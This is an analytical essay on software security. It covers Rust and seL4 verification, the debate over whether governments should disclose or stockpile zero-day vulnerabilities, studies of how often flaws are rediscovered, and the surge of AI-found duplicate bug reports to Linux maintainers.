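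Rust is a programming language that offers low-level control similar to that of C++ but prevents these errors. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner no longer exists. Other parts of the program can borrow the data. Several can read it at once, but a part that changes it must have exclusive access. The compiler checks these rules and rejects any program in which borrowed data could disappear or change while another part is using it. For example, a program would not compile if one part held a borrowed table entry while another rebuilt the table.

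The compiler cannot always determine a list's length in advance, so Rust checks each list position the program accesses while it runs, and stops the program if the position is out of range. An attacker might still crash the program this way, but could not read the memory beyond the list.

Google has tested this approach at scale in Android. Memory-safety errors had been the largest source of Android's vulnerabilities since its first release, according to the Android Open Source Project. Google introduced Rust as an alternative to C and C++, mainly for new code. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) shows that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. The drop in the count shows a real improvement, whereas the share alone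 could have fallen because other flaws became more common.

Vander Stoep, who works at Google, also compared how often these flaws occur. Android's C and C++ code had historically contained about 1,000 known memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. Its roughly 5 million lines of Rust had contained one, a rate of 0.2 per million lines, and Google fixed it before release. An estimate based on one flaw is imprecise, but the difference is too large to be luck. The true rate for Rust might plausibly be as high as 1.1 per million lines, which is still about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. However, people have had much longer to search the C and C++ code, so the gap may narrow as they find more flaws in the Rust code.

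Rust also lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe" for operations the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. If these lines were as faulty as C or C++ code, they would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities, but Google knew of only one.

Old code is a harder problem. Mozilla says it cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++. In November 2026, Google patched a critical Android flaw that could let an attacker take over a phone without any action by its user. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) traces the flaw to a memory error in a C++ file whose copyright notice dates from 2017, though the error may be newer. The article also reports that 43.6% of active Android devices run versions that no longer receive fixes.

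Google concentrates on new and actively changing code, and the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by more than three quarters without a wholesale rewrite. Developers can also replace the riskiest old parts first, as Google's Chromium browser project has done with the code that reads PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format. Rust may also save money over time. Android's programmers spent about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than in C++, and withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

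A memory-safe language does not prevent design mistakes. In one of the Firefox flaws, a compromised process that handled web pages could send any image to the browser's privileged process to be decoded as desktop wallpaper. The privileged process should not have trusted the sender, but a compiler cannot detect misplaced trust. Mozilla's AI search found this flaw, so searching can catch some mistakes that languages cannot. Neither method prevents mistakes that owners make when setting up a system, such as the access rules that let Chelsea Manning copy diplomatic cables.

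### Proving a program correct

Formal verification can rule out more kinds of error than a memory-safe language can. It proves that a program behaves as its specification requires for every possible input. *seL4*, a paper first published in 2009, shows why testing cannot prove this. A program divides x by y if x is smaller than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Tests with x = 4, y = 2 and x = 8, y = 16 run every line without error, but the program divides by zero when x = 0, y = −1 or x = −1, y = 0.

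The paper reports that researchers at the Australian research centre NICTA verified an operating-system kernel called seL4. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so any fault in it can do unlimited damage. seL4 is a microkernel, which contains as little code as possible and leaves jobs such as controlling devices to ordinary programs.

The researchers described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification defines what each operation must do. For example, it lets the scheduler choose any program that is ready to run. The executable specification defines how the kernel makes that choice, using priorities and turns. The third level is the C code.

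They then had to show that each level does only what the level above it allows. Let R(s, σ) mean that state s of the more detailed version corresponds to state σ of the more abstract one. The proof shows that

if R(s, σ) holds and the detailed version can move from s to s′, then the abstract version can move from σ to some σ′ such that R(s′, σ′) holds.

The researchers proved this between the C code and the executable specification, and again between the executable and abstract specifications. The C code therefore never does anything that the abstract specification forbids. The proof assumes nothing about how programs running on the kernel behave, so it covers malicious ones. It also rules out buffer overflows, use-after-free errors and kernel operations that never finish. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked each step.

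The proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and leaves out its startup code. It is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on reusable tools and methods. The researchers found 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing, early use and static analysis had caught only 16.

The researchers estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years. If the effort grew only in proportion to the length of the code, a proof for the 429,699 lines of the OpenSSL version that contained Heartbleed would take about 340 person-years. Later changes also take a lot of work. One new feature added less than 5% to seL4's code but needed about one person-year of further proof, because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on.

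A common objection is that such a proof applies only to a mathematical model of the system. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and the parts written in assembly language were correct. On some processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, such as that devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel. The proof that programs cannot learn each other's secrets does not cover what one program might infer from the timing of another's actions. The specification may also allow behaviour that users do not want.

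The seL4 project replies that people can check a short list of assumptions much more easily than thousands of lines of code. Its record supports this. By its own account, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since researchers completed the proof in 2009, although people have found errors in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. The project also quotes independent researchers who tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found translation errors in every compiler they tested except the then-current development version of CompCert, whose core has a similar proof. They had spent about six years of processor time looking for one there.

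The security proofs also require the owner to set up the system correctly. If two programs are supposed to be isolated, for example, neither can have permission to write to the other's memory. For some configurations, the seL4 project provides a verified program that reads a description of the intended permissions and sets them when the system starts, but someone still has to write that description correctly.

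Verified software can also make containment more reliable. seL4 is the kind of small, thoroughly checked core that Ross Anderson doubted designers would build soon. It can keep a critical program separate from untrusted software on the same machine, even if that software is full of flaws.

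## The case that a flaw can stay unknown to others for years

Software makers can fix only the flaws they know about, so they rely on finders to report them. Some people doubt that finders should always do so. If others rarely find the same flaw, keeping it secret does little harm, whereas publishing it helps attackers break into any machine that still lacks the patch. A government that keeps a flaw secret can also use it to spy.

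In 2017 Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws secret. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he wrote of using them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". Clary points out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (2017) that, for anyone who accepts that intelligence agencies and police should do some hacking, each patched flaw closes off a legitimate target. Disclosure also wastes the work that went into the exploit and may reveal how an agency operates.

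*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the slides for a joint talk by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, lists two ways in which low rediscovery could favour keeping a flaw secret. Flaws may be hard to find, so a rival is unlikely to find the one an agency keeps. Or flaws may be so numerous that fixing one protects hardly anybody. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that are equally hard to find, and a rival knows ten of them. The chance that the agency's flaw is among the ten is 1%, and even if it is, reporting it leaves the rival with nine others. But anyone who keeps a flaw for this second reason must expect rivals to hold other flaws in the same program, which gives its users a strong reason to assume breach.

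### "Nobody but us"

American intelligence officials use the phrase "nobody but us", or NOBUS, for a flaw that they believe only their own side can exploit. They could be right for several reasons. Breaking a weak form of encryption might take more computing power than any rival has. An attack might require a secret key, or access to a cable that carries the target's traffic. Rivals might also be looking for flaws elsewhere.

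Clary considers the possibility that American agencies and their foreign rivals may search very different software because they have different needs. He quotes Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, who saw "no clear evidence" that the zero-days Russia and China use overlap with those of US intelligence. But governments don't publish the zero-days they hold, so outsiders would have little evidence of an overlap even if it were large.

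This kind of advantage can also disappear as computing power gets cheaper, or if a rival steals a key or begins searching the same software. Even when finding a flaw takes rare skill, a much less skilled attacker can often run the finished exploit.

### Rescorla's decision table

Rescorla derived his condition for disclosure from a table of four outcomes. He imagined a researcher who is the first to find a flaw in widely used software and can either report it or keep quiet. As before, C_pub is the cost of public exploitation and C_priv is the extra cost of private exploitation.

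| | Nobody else finds the flaw | An attacker finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | C_pub | C_pub |
| Keep quiet | 0 | C_priv + C_pub |

Dividing both sides of his condition, p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub, by the sum of the two costs gives a threshold for p, the chance of rediscovery:

p > C_pub / (C_priv + C_pub).

Suppose public exploitation would cost $100 million and private exploitation $25 million. The threshold is then 100/125, the 80% mentioned earlier. With a 30% chance of rediscovery, silence has an expected cost of $37.5 million (30% of $125 million), compared with $100 million for disclosure. If public and private exploitation would cost the same, the threshold falls to 100/200, or 50%.

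Whether real flaws reach these thresholds depends partly on how long the software stays in use. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated a 5.7% chance of rediscovery per year for one collection of exploits. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery is 44% after ten years, which is below both thresholds. But the chance takes less than four years to pass the 20% threshold that applies when private exploitation does four times as much damage.

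Rescorla also argued that disclosure might not be worthwhile even if rediscovery were certain, because most people would rather suffer a loss later than now. Economists express this preference as a discount rate. With an average wait of about four years before rediscovery, he calculated that the future cost counts for 89% of its full value at a discount rate of 3% a year, and 66% at 12%. At the 3% rate, disclosure would be worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker cost at least 12% more than disclosure. At the 12% rate, it would have to cost at least 52% more.

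He doubted that the difference was even 10%, and cited a claim that attackers' secrets came out after about a month on average. That estimate looks far too short for careful attackers. The exploits in RAND's collection, which came from a private research group, had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years.

### How the assumptions affect the answer

The table uses a fixed C_pub, but patching can reduce it. If automatic updates cut the cost of public exploitation from $100 million to $25 million and private exploitation still costs $25 million, the threshold falls from 80% to 50%. Rescorla wrote that faster patching would make disclosure more attractive. He added that a maker whose source code is secret might avoid some of the cost by including the fix in a routine update without announcing the flaw, though attackers might still find it by studying the update. C_pub rises again if attackers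 develop exploits faster.

Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order, which, as he acknowledged, favors the case against disclosure. From this he concluded that the chance of rediscovering a flaw is no greater than the chance of first discovering it. This conclusion fails if some flaws are much easier to find than others.

Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, and a team has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 2% chance of finding each hard one. On average, a team finds 90 easy flaws and 18 hard ones, so its chance of finding a flaw picked at random is about 11%. But a second team working independently will find, on average, about 81 of the first team's 108 flaws, or 75%, because a flaw that one team has found is likely to be easy. Rescorla conceded that people may rediscover the obvious flaws while a large number of others remain hidden. A finder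 who can tell which flaws are easy has good reason to report them, even if the average chance of rediscovery is low.

His assumption that every rediscoverer is hostile favours disclosure. If half of them are white hats who report the flaw, half of the rediscoveries do not lead to private exploitation. With equal costs, the threshold then rises from 50% to 67%.

The table also assumes that the researcher does nothing with the flaw. If an intelligence agency uses it to gather information worth B, disclosure is better only when p × (C_priv + C_pub) exceeds C_pub + B. With both costs at $100 million and B at $50 million, the threshold is 75%. But the agency gets the benefit, while the companies and hospitals that run the software bear most of the risk. Using an exploit also adds to the risk, since a target who records the attack may learn how to copy it.

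### The replies in favour of disclosure

Supporters of disclosure dispute the low estimates of rediscovery. Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris, at Harvard, estimated a rate of 10–15%, compared with 1–6% in earlier work. In their part of the slides, they conclude that keeping flaws secret does more harm when rediscovery is more common. That is sound, but 15% is still below Rescorla's 50% threshold. By his table, disclosure would be justified at that rate only if private exploitation did almost six times as much damage as public exploitation, or if patching reduced C_pub.

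The slides also list another reply, that any chance of rediscovery, however small, may be too high. A government might reasonably take this view of a flaw in equipment that controls a power grid, where one attack could do damage that no intelligence would justify. But as a general rule, refusing to accept any risk would also rule out disclosure, which puts every machine that stays unpatched at risk.

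AI models may strengthen the case for disclosure. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) describes a "deluge of software vulnerabilities that these models are finding and exploiting". If rivals can run similar models on the same code, an agency has less reason to believe that only its own experts can find a flaw. Separate runs of one model can find different flaws, so a rival may not find the same ones in a single run, but it can run the model many times.

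### EternalBlue

None of these estimates covers theft. The NSA developed an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in the file-sharing code of Microsoft Windows. An attacker who could connect to the file-sharing service on a vulnerable machine could run commands there without a password. The agency kept the flaw secret from Microsoft so that it could use the exploit in its operations.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of the NSA's tools. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) notes that the group began leaking them in 2016. It published one of them, EternalBlue, on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, which suggests that somebody had warned the company, but many computer owners had not installed the patch.

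On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment to restore them. It used EternalBlue to copy itself between machines without any action by their users. Within days it had reached about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in Britain. The security company Flashpoint (2017) noted that NotPetya, another destructive program, also spread through a Windows flaw that year.

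Nobody had to rediscover the flaw for this to happen. In Rescorla's table, p should therefore be the chance that an attacker gets the flaw by any route. If the chance of rediscovery is 5% a year, it comes to 30% over seven years. Adding a 2% chance each year that somebody steals the agency's tools raises the total to 39%. One theft can also expose the whole collection at once, while rediscovery usually exposes one flaw at a time.

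A leaked exploit, such as the one the Shadow Brokers released, can also do more damage than an ordinary disclosure because it gives attackers a finished tool. Rescorla cited research by Browne and colleagues, who found that break-ins stay relatively rare while attackers have only a description of a flaw and rise sharply once tools are available.

Defenders of secrecy can fairly answer that owners had two months to patch the machines WannaCry spread through, and that an earlier disclosure would also have exposed unpatched machines. But attackers would then have had to write the exploit themselves, which would have given owners more time. Better protection of the tools would also help, though both the NSA and the CIA lost some. WikiLeaks published material on the CIA's stockpile in March 2017. Clary, writing that week, acknowledged that RAND's study did not address theft and that theft made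 stockpiling riskier, but still suggested that the government "may be stockpiling just enough".

### How the United States decides

The US government decides which flaws to keep secret through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. Zetter traces the process to 2010 in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Its board includes the NSA, the CIA, the military's Cyber Command, and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. Some members want flaws for their own operations, and others have systems to protect.

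An agency that finds a zero-day describes it to the secretariat, which is the NSA, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, and they have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work. If they cannot agree, the board votes. The agency that found the flaw has seven business days to act on a vote to disclose. If the board votes to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders each year. If the government learns that criminals or foreign rivals are exploiting the flaw, the board has one business day to decide whether to disclose it. This rule helps only when somebody notices the attacks. The board can also restrict how agencies use a flaw, or tell only selected organisations about it.

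The government kept the process secret until 2014, when officials revealed it while denying that the NSA had known about Heartbleed. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA had reviewed flaws, and had done so internally. The White House published a revised charter in November 2017, partly because of allegations that major attacks had used flaws the government withheld, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. The Washington Times (2017) also mentions the loss of classified hacking tools.

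The 2017 charter put the National Security Council in charge. The charter requires the board to give priority to the public interest and the security of critical systems unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. It also describes disclosure as in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases". Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, questioned whether the board could judge the risk. She said even Microsoft struggled to find out which medical devices, banking machines and other products contained a given piece of its code.

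Officials have said that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. This percentage is little guide to which flaws the government keeps, because the board could disclose many minor flaws and keep the most useful ones. Agencies can also exclude from the review flaws they buy under a non-disclosure agreement and some they receive from foreign governments, although they must report these to the board's chair.

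The first public count of disclosures appeared in January 2025, in the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It lists 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new cases and ten were flaws the board had chosen to keep in earlier years. The office did not publish the total number of new cases, so the number kept is unknown. If the board disclosed 90% of new cases, it kept about three that year, and if it disclosed half, it kept 29. The office said that the intelligence agencies don't collect data on how many of the disclosed flaws software makers then patched. It also did not explain why the board changed its mind about the ten older flaws. If the board did so because others had begun to exploit them, knowing this would have given the public some evidence of how often rivals find the flaws that the government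 keeps.

Only the duty to report to Congress is law. The rest of the process is policy, which a president can change. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told Zetter he could easily imagine the Trump administration keeping flaws secret by default. In September 2026, *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) called for changes to the process because AI was about to produce a flood of vulnerabilities.

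The administration has meanwhile set up a separate channel for flaws that AI models find. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, criticised the order that month for not explaining how such flaws would reach defenders. In July the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse established under the order. It is meant to get flaws fixed, unlike the VEP, which decides which flaws the government will keep. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the Treasury, the Department of War and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, jointly run Gold Eagle. Companies can take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle checks reports of flaws, merges duplicates and passes the results to software makers through an existing disclosure system.

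## How often a second party finds the same flaw

Rescorla's case for silence depends on how often somebody else finds the same flaw, and in 2004 he had no good figures for this. The two main attempts to measure it appeared in 2017. One followed exploits that a private group had kept secret, and its best-known result is 5.7%. The other counted flaws that more than one person had reported to the software's maker, and its best-known result is 12.7%. Neither figure is simply the chance per year that someone else will find a given flaw. Both studies also use data from before language models could search code for flaws.

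### How long secret exploits lasted

RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart obtained the records of a private group, which they call BUSBY, that finds flaws and builds exploits. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, including 55 for Microsoft products and 39 for Linux. They believed the collection was fairly representative of what a sophisticated government might hold. The collection left out an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits because of current operations.

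An exploit counted as dead once its flaw became public. By March 2016, outsiders had exposed the flaws behind 36% of the exploits, and BUSBY itself had published those behind another 4%. The flaws behind 38% were still unknown to the public. In 10% of cases the maker had removed the flaw while rewriting code, apparently without recognising it, and the status of the remaining 12% was uncertain.

To estimate how long an exploit lasts, Ablon and Bogart used the 127 exploits with a known discovery date that were either still secret or exposed by outsiders. Of these, 63 had died. Averaging only those 63 lifetimes would give too low a figure, because the longest-lived exploits were still alive when the study ended. They therefore used survival analysis, which takes into account that the surviving exploits lasted at least until the end of the study. By this estimate, a quarter of exploits die within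 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter last more than 9.53 years.

To calculate the mean life of 6.9 years, Ablon and Bogart also had to assume that exploits die at a constant rate, since nobody knew how long the surviving ones would last. They added together the time for which they could follow each exploit and got about 434 years, with 63 deaths, so they estimated the rate at 0.145 deaths per exploit per year. At a constant rate, the mean life is 1 divided by the rate, or 6.9 years. With so few exploits, the true mean could plausibly lie between 5.4 and 8.8 years.

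The rate may not be constant. About 21% of the exploits died in their first year, compared with about 9% to 11% of the survivors in each of the next three. Ablon and Bogart did not consider this strong evidence of a change, given the small numbers. But a falling rate would fit the idea that people find the easy flaws first, and it would mean that an exploit that has lasted a year is less likely to die in the following year than a new one.

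Ablon and Bogart also examined whether an agency could predict which flaws others are likely to find soon, using characteristics such as the type of flaw, the operating system and whether the source code was public. None reliably predicted a long or short life. Exploits for open-source programs lasted 6.5 years on average, and those for closed-source programs lasted 6.9. The sample was too small to rule out real differences, but an agency could not use these results to choose which flaws to report.

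### Why 5.7% a year does not match a life of 6.9 years

If exploits died at a constant rate of 5.7% a year, their mean life would be about 17 years. A mean life of 6.9 years implies a rate of 13.5% a year. The 5.7% and 6.9-year figures both come from BUSBY's records, but Ablon and Bogart calculated them in different ways.

For the lower figure, Ablon and Bogart imagined an organisation that reviews its stock of flaws once a year. According to Ablon's slides, the organisation adds new flaws throughout the year, then calculates the percentage that outsiders have found and published, discards those flaws and starts again. Ablon and Bogart did this for every year in the records and reported the median, 5.76%.

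This procedure gives a lower result partly because many flaws join the stock during the year and have only a few months to die. The stock also included exploits whose flaws had disappeared in a rewrite or whose fate was uncertain, while the estimate of lifetimes left them out. Suppose a group starts the year with 60 flaws, finds 40 more at an even pace, and loses them at the rate that gives a mean life of 6.9 years. It would lose about 8 of the old flaws and 3 of the new ones, or 11% of the 100. If it also held 25 exploits of uncertain fate, those 11 losses would be about 9% of the whole stock.

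Using a median probably lowers the figure further, because a median gives no extra weight to the worst years. The yearly percentages varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 points, which is larger than the median. The effect is clearer over shorter periods. When Ablon and Bogart repeated the exercise with 90-day intervals, the median was 0.87%, and four such quarters would give only 3.4% a year. With 30-day intervals the median was zero, although outsiders had exposed dozens of the flaws.

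Treating the whole 14 years as one interval gives 40%, but this is not the chance that a flaw becomes public within 14 years. BUSBY found most of its flaws well after 2002, so most had far less than 14 years to become public. The 40% also appears to include the 4% that BUSBY published itself.

The 5.7% figure is useful for estimating what share of a stock of flaws will need replacing in a typical year. The 13.5% implied by the mean life is a better estimate for deciding whether to keep one newly found flaw.

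### What the rates imply over time

The table applies the formula for cumulative discovery to both of RAND's figures. The last row uses ten times the lower rate, purely for illustration.

| Assumed rate | Chance within one year | Chance within ten years | Time until the chance reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median yearly loss from a stock | 5.7% | 44% | 51 years |
| Mean life of 6.9 years | 13.5% | 77% | 21 years |
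| Ten times the rate in the top row | 44% | 99.7% | 5 years |

A tenfold rate of rediscovery gives a yearly chance of 44% rather than 57% because the rate applies continuously to the flaws that have not yet been rediscovered, and fewer of those remain as the year goes on.

The argument for secrecy depends heavily on which of RAND's two figures is used. At 5.7% a year, the cumulative chance of rediscovery passes Rescorla's 50% threshold for equal private and public damage after about twelve years. At 13.5%, it passes the threshold in less than five years, and a lot of widely used software stays in service longer than that.

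Even the higher figure covers only discoveries that became public. If a foreign intelligence service had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, Ablon and Bogart would have counted the exploit as alive. They could not measure this hidden overlap, though they acknowledged that governments care about it most. It might be larger than the overlap with public discoveries, because rival agencies look for similar flaws in similar ways, or smaller, because they tend to stop searching a product once they have a few good exploits for it.

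### Flaws that two people reported

Another way to measure rediscovery is to look at who reports flaws to software makers. In 2005 Andy Ozment, replying to Rescorla, went through Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and counted how often the company had credited more than one finder. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives his result as just under 8% in one passage and 6.84% in another. Ozment could not tell whether people credited together had worked independently, and he could see only second discoveries reported soon after the first.

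Herr and his co-authors extended this method to the public and internal records of four projects. They examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical by the projects. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if the project had credited two independent finders or merged reports from different people. In February 2011, for example, a member of the Chrome community reported a flaw in the browser, and a Microsoft employee reported the same one eleven days later.

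Of the 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For OpenSSL it was 3.5%, but this is based on two duplicates among 57 flaws, and the project kept poor records of second reports. Heartbleed, for example, was discovered twice but counted as a single discovery because OpenSSL's vulnerability page credits only Neel Mehta.

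The first version of the paper, published in July 2017, gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox. For Chrome, it relied on the label "duplicate" in the project's database. Some of these labels linked two reports generated by ClusterFuzz, Google's automatic fuzzing system, and others linked two reports from the same person. The October revision used Chrome duplicates that had been checked by hand, required two different finders, and counted only flaws in the version of the browser released to the general public. It still counted flaws found by both ClusterFuzz and an outsider. For Firefox, stricter checks on severity and on who had reported each flaw lowered the rate from 17.1% to 14.0%.

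The revised paper also leaves out a thought experiment that had applied its rediscovery rates to an estimate of the NSA's stock of flaws. It explains that no public research shows how the flaws a government holds differ from others.

### Why 12.7% is not a yearly rate

Herr and colleagues calculated the share of all flaws that had a duplicate. This is not an annual rate, although they sometimes describe it as one. They could observe a duplicate only between the first report of a flaw and the public release of a fix, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that the maker has already repaired. Someone connected with OpenSSL told them that this window could be as short as seven days in open-source projects.

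About one flaw in eight (12.7%) therefore received a second report before it was fixed. Calculating the chance of a second report within a year would require knowing how long each flaw stayed open. If every flaw had stayed open for a month, and second reports had kept arriving at the same rate for a year, the yearly chance would be about 80%. But nobody knows whether the rate would have held, since the most obvious flaws probably receive their second reports first.

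Most of the duplicates came early. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second report within a month and 10.2% within a year. The figures for Android were 13.9% and 21.9%, although its records gave only the month of each report, so "within a month" could mean almost two. This early clustering suggests that many rediscovered flaws are easy to find, but the method exaggerates the clustering because it stops counting reports of a flaw once the flaw is fixed. If the maker fixed a flaw in the second month, the data leave out anyone who would have found it in the sixth.

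### Why the studies disagree

Herr and colleagues objected to RAND's conclusion that rediscovery is as low as 6% a year, and especially to its figure of less than 1% in 90 days. They counted duplicates within three months for 9.5% of Chrome flaws and 20.2% of Android flaws. They also pointed out that RAND's data was small and secret, so nobody else could check it. This criticism is fair, but the percentages do not contradict each other, because they describe different flaws over different periods.

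BUSBY's researchers looked for flaws that they could turn into working exploits. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such people search in different places and use different methods from people who report the flaws they find. Many of the flaws in Herr and colleagues' data came from popular browsers and phones, where many people search the same code, sometimes with the same fuzzers and for the same rewards. Rediscovery may also depend on how serious a flaw is. Bugcrowd, which helps firms pay outsiders for reporting flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most serious flaws had been rediscovered, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two severity classes.

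The researchers also measured time differently. Ablon and Bogart counted from when BUSBY found a flaw, and could follow it for years if nobody exposed it. Herr and colleagues counted from the first report to the maker until the fix. A flaw that a second person would have found after three years could count as rediscovered in RAND's study, but almost never in Herr's.

The studies also differed on when two discoveries concern the same flaw. Herr and colleagues relied largely on each project's decision to merge two reports, which is partly a matter of judgement. Ablon and Bogart declared an exploit dead if anyone had mentioned the underlying bug in public, even without realising that it was a vulnerability. If an exploit combined several flaws, they declared it dead once any one of them was exposed.

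Ablon and Bogart did not count near misses. BUSBY had 24 exploits for flaws that lay very close in the code to others that became public. Nine of these exploits were still alive in March 2016, although the makers had patched the neighbouring flaws. In another case, Microsoft patched a flaw in one of its products, but the same flaw remained undiscovered in another company's product that reused the code. A second party can thus find a flaw very close to a secret one, or even the same flaw in another program, without making the secret exploit useless.

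In 2013, Matthew Finifter and two colleagues calculated a mean rediscovery rate of 4.6% for Chrome, less than half the rate Herr and colleagues later found. The two studies counted rediscoveries differently and covered different periods, so it is hard to say how much of the gap reflects a real increase.

The most direct evidence about the flaws a government holds comes from the Shadow Brokers leak. According to Herr and colleagues, it contained five serious vulnerabilities. Someone else had already found one of them, and the software's maker had patched it. That is a rate of 20%, but a sample of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Herr and colleagues also advised scepticism, since nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its flaws the leak contained.

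### Duplicate reports from AI tools

By 2026, many people were using AI models to search for flaws, and the programmers who maintain Linux began to receive duplicate reports. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle reports to the Linux kernel's security list, described the change in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) in April. About two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. That rose to around ten a week in 2025, but the extra reports were AI-generated and mostly worthless. In 2026 the list was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to cope. Every day, two different people reported the same bug, which by his account had never happened before.

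In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained that the list had become almost impossible to manage. He blamed "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", in a message quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. According to the kernel's new documentation, bugs found with AI surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". Torvalds's complaint was about repetition, though TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* calls the reports useless. Maintainers were spending their time telling people that their bug had already been fixed a week or a month before.

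The increase in reports could alone explain why duplicates went from unheard of to daily, even if AI tools did not tend to find the same flaws. The old volume of two or three reports a week is about 130 a year, and the new volume of five to ten a day is about 2,700. If the kernel had 10,000 flaws, all equally likely to turn up in any report, and nobody fixed them during the year, the expected number of matching pairs among N reports would be about N²/(2 × 10,000). That is less than one pair a year at the old volume and about 375 a year, or one a day, at the new one.

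Duplicate reports often arrive on the same day, which a higher volume of reports would not explain. If reports of the same flaw came at random times during the year, only about one pair in 365 would fall on the same day. This suggests that people are pointing similar tools at the same code at the same time, perhaps when a new model or a new version of Linux comes out. The timing of the reports is therefore better evidence than their volume that AI makes discoveries less independent.

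Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* explains that the list is private, so a researcher cannot check whether someone else has already reported a bug. If the reports were public, many people who found a bug second would see the first report and not send their own. Maintainers would have less work, but they would no longer see how often people find the same flaw.

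None of these accounts includes a measured rediscovery rate for flaws found by AI. Tarreau described five to ten reports a day but did not say how many were duplicates. One duplicate a day would be 10% to 20% of reports, but that number is a guess. It is also a share of reports, so it cannot be compared directly with the 12.7% in the 2017 study, which is a share of flaws.

Torvalds concluded that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret". This is reasonable for a flaw that turns up when someone runs a widely available model on popular code, but less convincing for one that appears only once in a thousand runs, like the OpenBSD flaw, or that requires a model few people can use. Duplicate reports also come from people who chose to report, so they cannot show how often two intelligence agencies using their own tools find the same flaw.

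Better tools can also expose flaws that have been secret for years. Suppose the chance of discovery stays at RAND's lower figure of 5.7% a year for ten years, and then a new method raises the rate tenfold. The total chance of discovery would then reach 95% in about four more years, instead of the 41 more it would have taken at the old rate.

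## Whether fixing flaws runs down the supply

If better tools expose hidden flaws sooner, makers can also fix them sooner. How much safer this makes a program depends on how many flaws remain. Fixing ten flaws would make an attacker's search much harder if the program had twenty, but would make almost no difference if it had ten thousand. Researchers can't count undiscovered flaws, so they try to infer the number from how quickly discoveries slow down.

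### Estimating the stock from the pace of discovery

Rescorla used the Goel-Okumoto model, which engineers had developed to predict software failures. It assumes that a release contains N flaws and that each has the same constant discovery rate, b. He also assumed that fixes add no new flaws. After t years a fraction e^(−bt) of the flaws is still unknown, so the number of discoveries per year at that point is

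N × b × e^(−bt).

The pace of discovery falls because each flaw found leaves one fewer to find. The table compares three programs in which people find 18 flaws in the first year.

| Flaws at release | Discovery rate of each flaw | Found in each of the first five years | Still unknown after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% a year | 18, 15, 12, 10, 8 | 37 |
| 1,800 | 1% a year | 18, 18, 18, 17, 17 | 1,712 |
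| 18,000 | 0.1% a year | 18, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 17,910 |

In the program with 100 flaws, each year's count is about 82% of the one before. Someone who knew only the five counts could extend the series and add it up to get a total of about 100. This doesn't work for the two larger programs, because their counts barely fall. Chance alone moves a yearly count of 18 up or down by about four, so nobody could tell from five years of data whether 1,700 flaws remain or 18,000.

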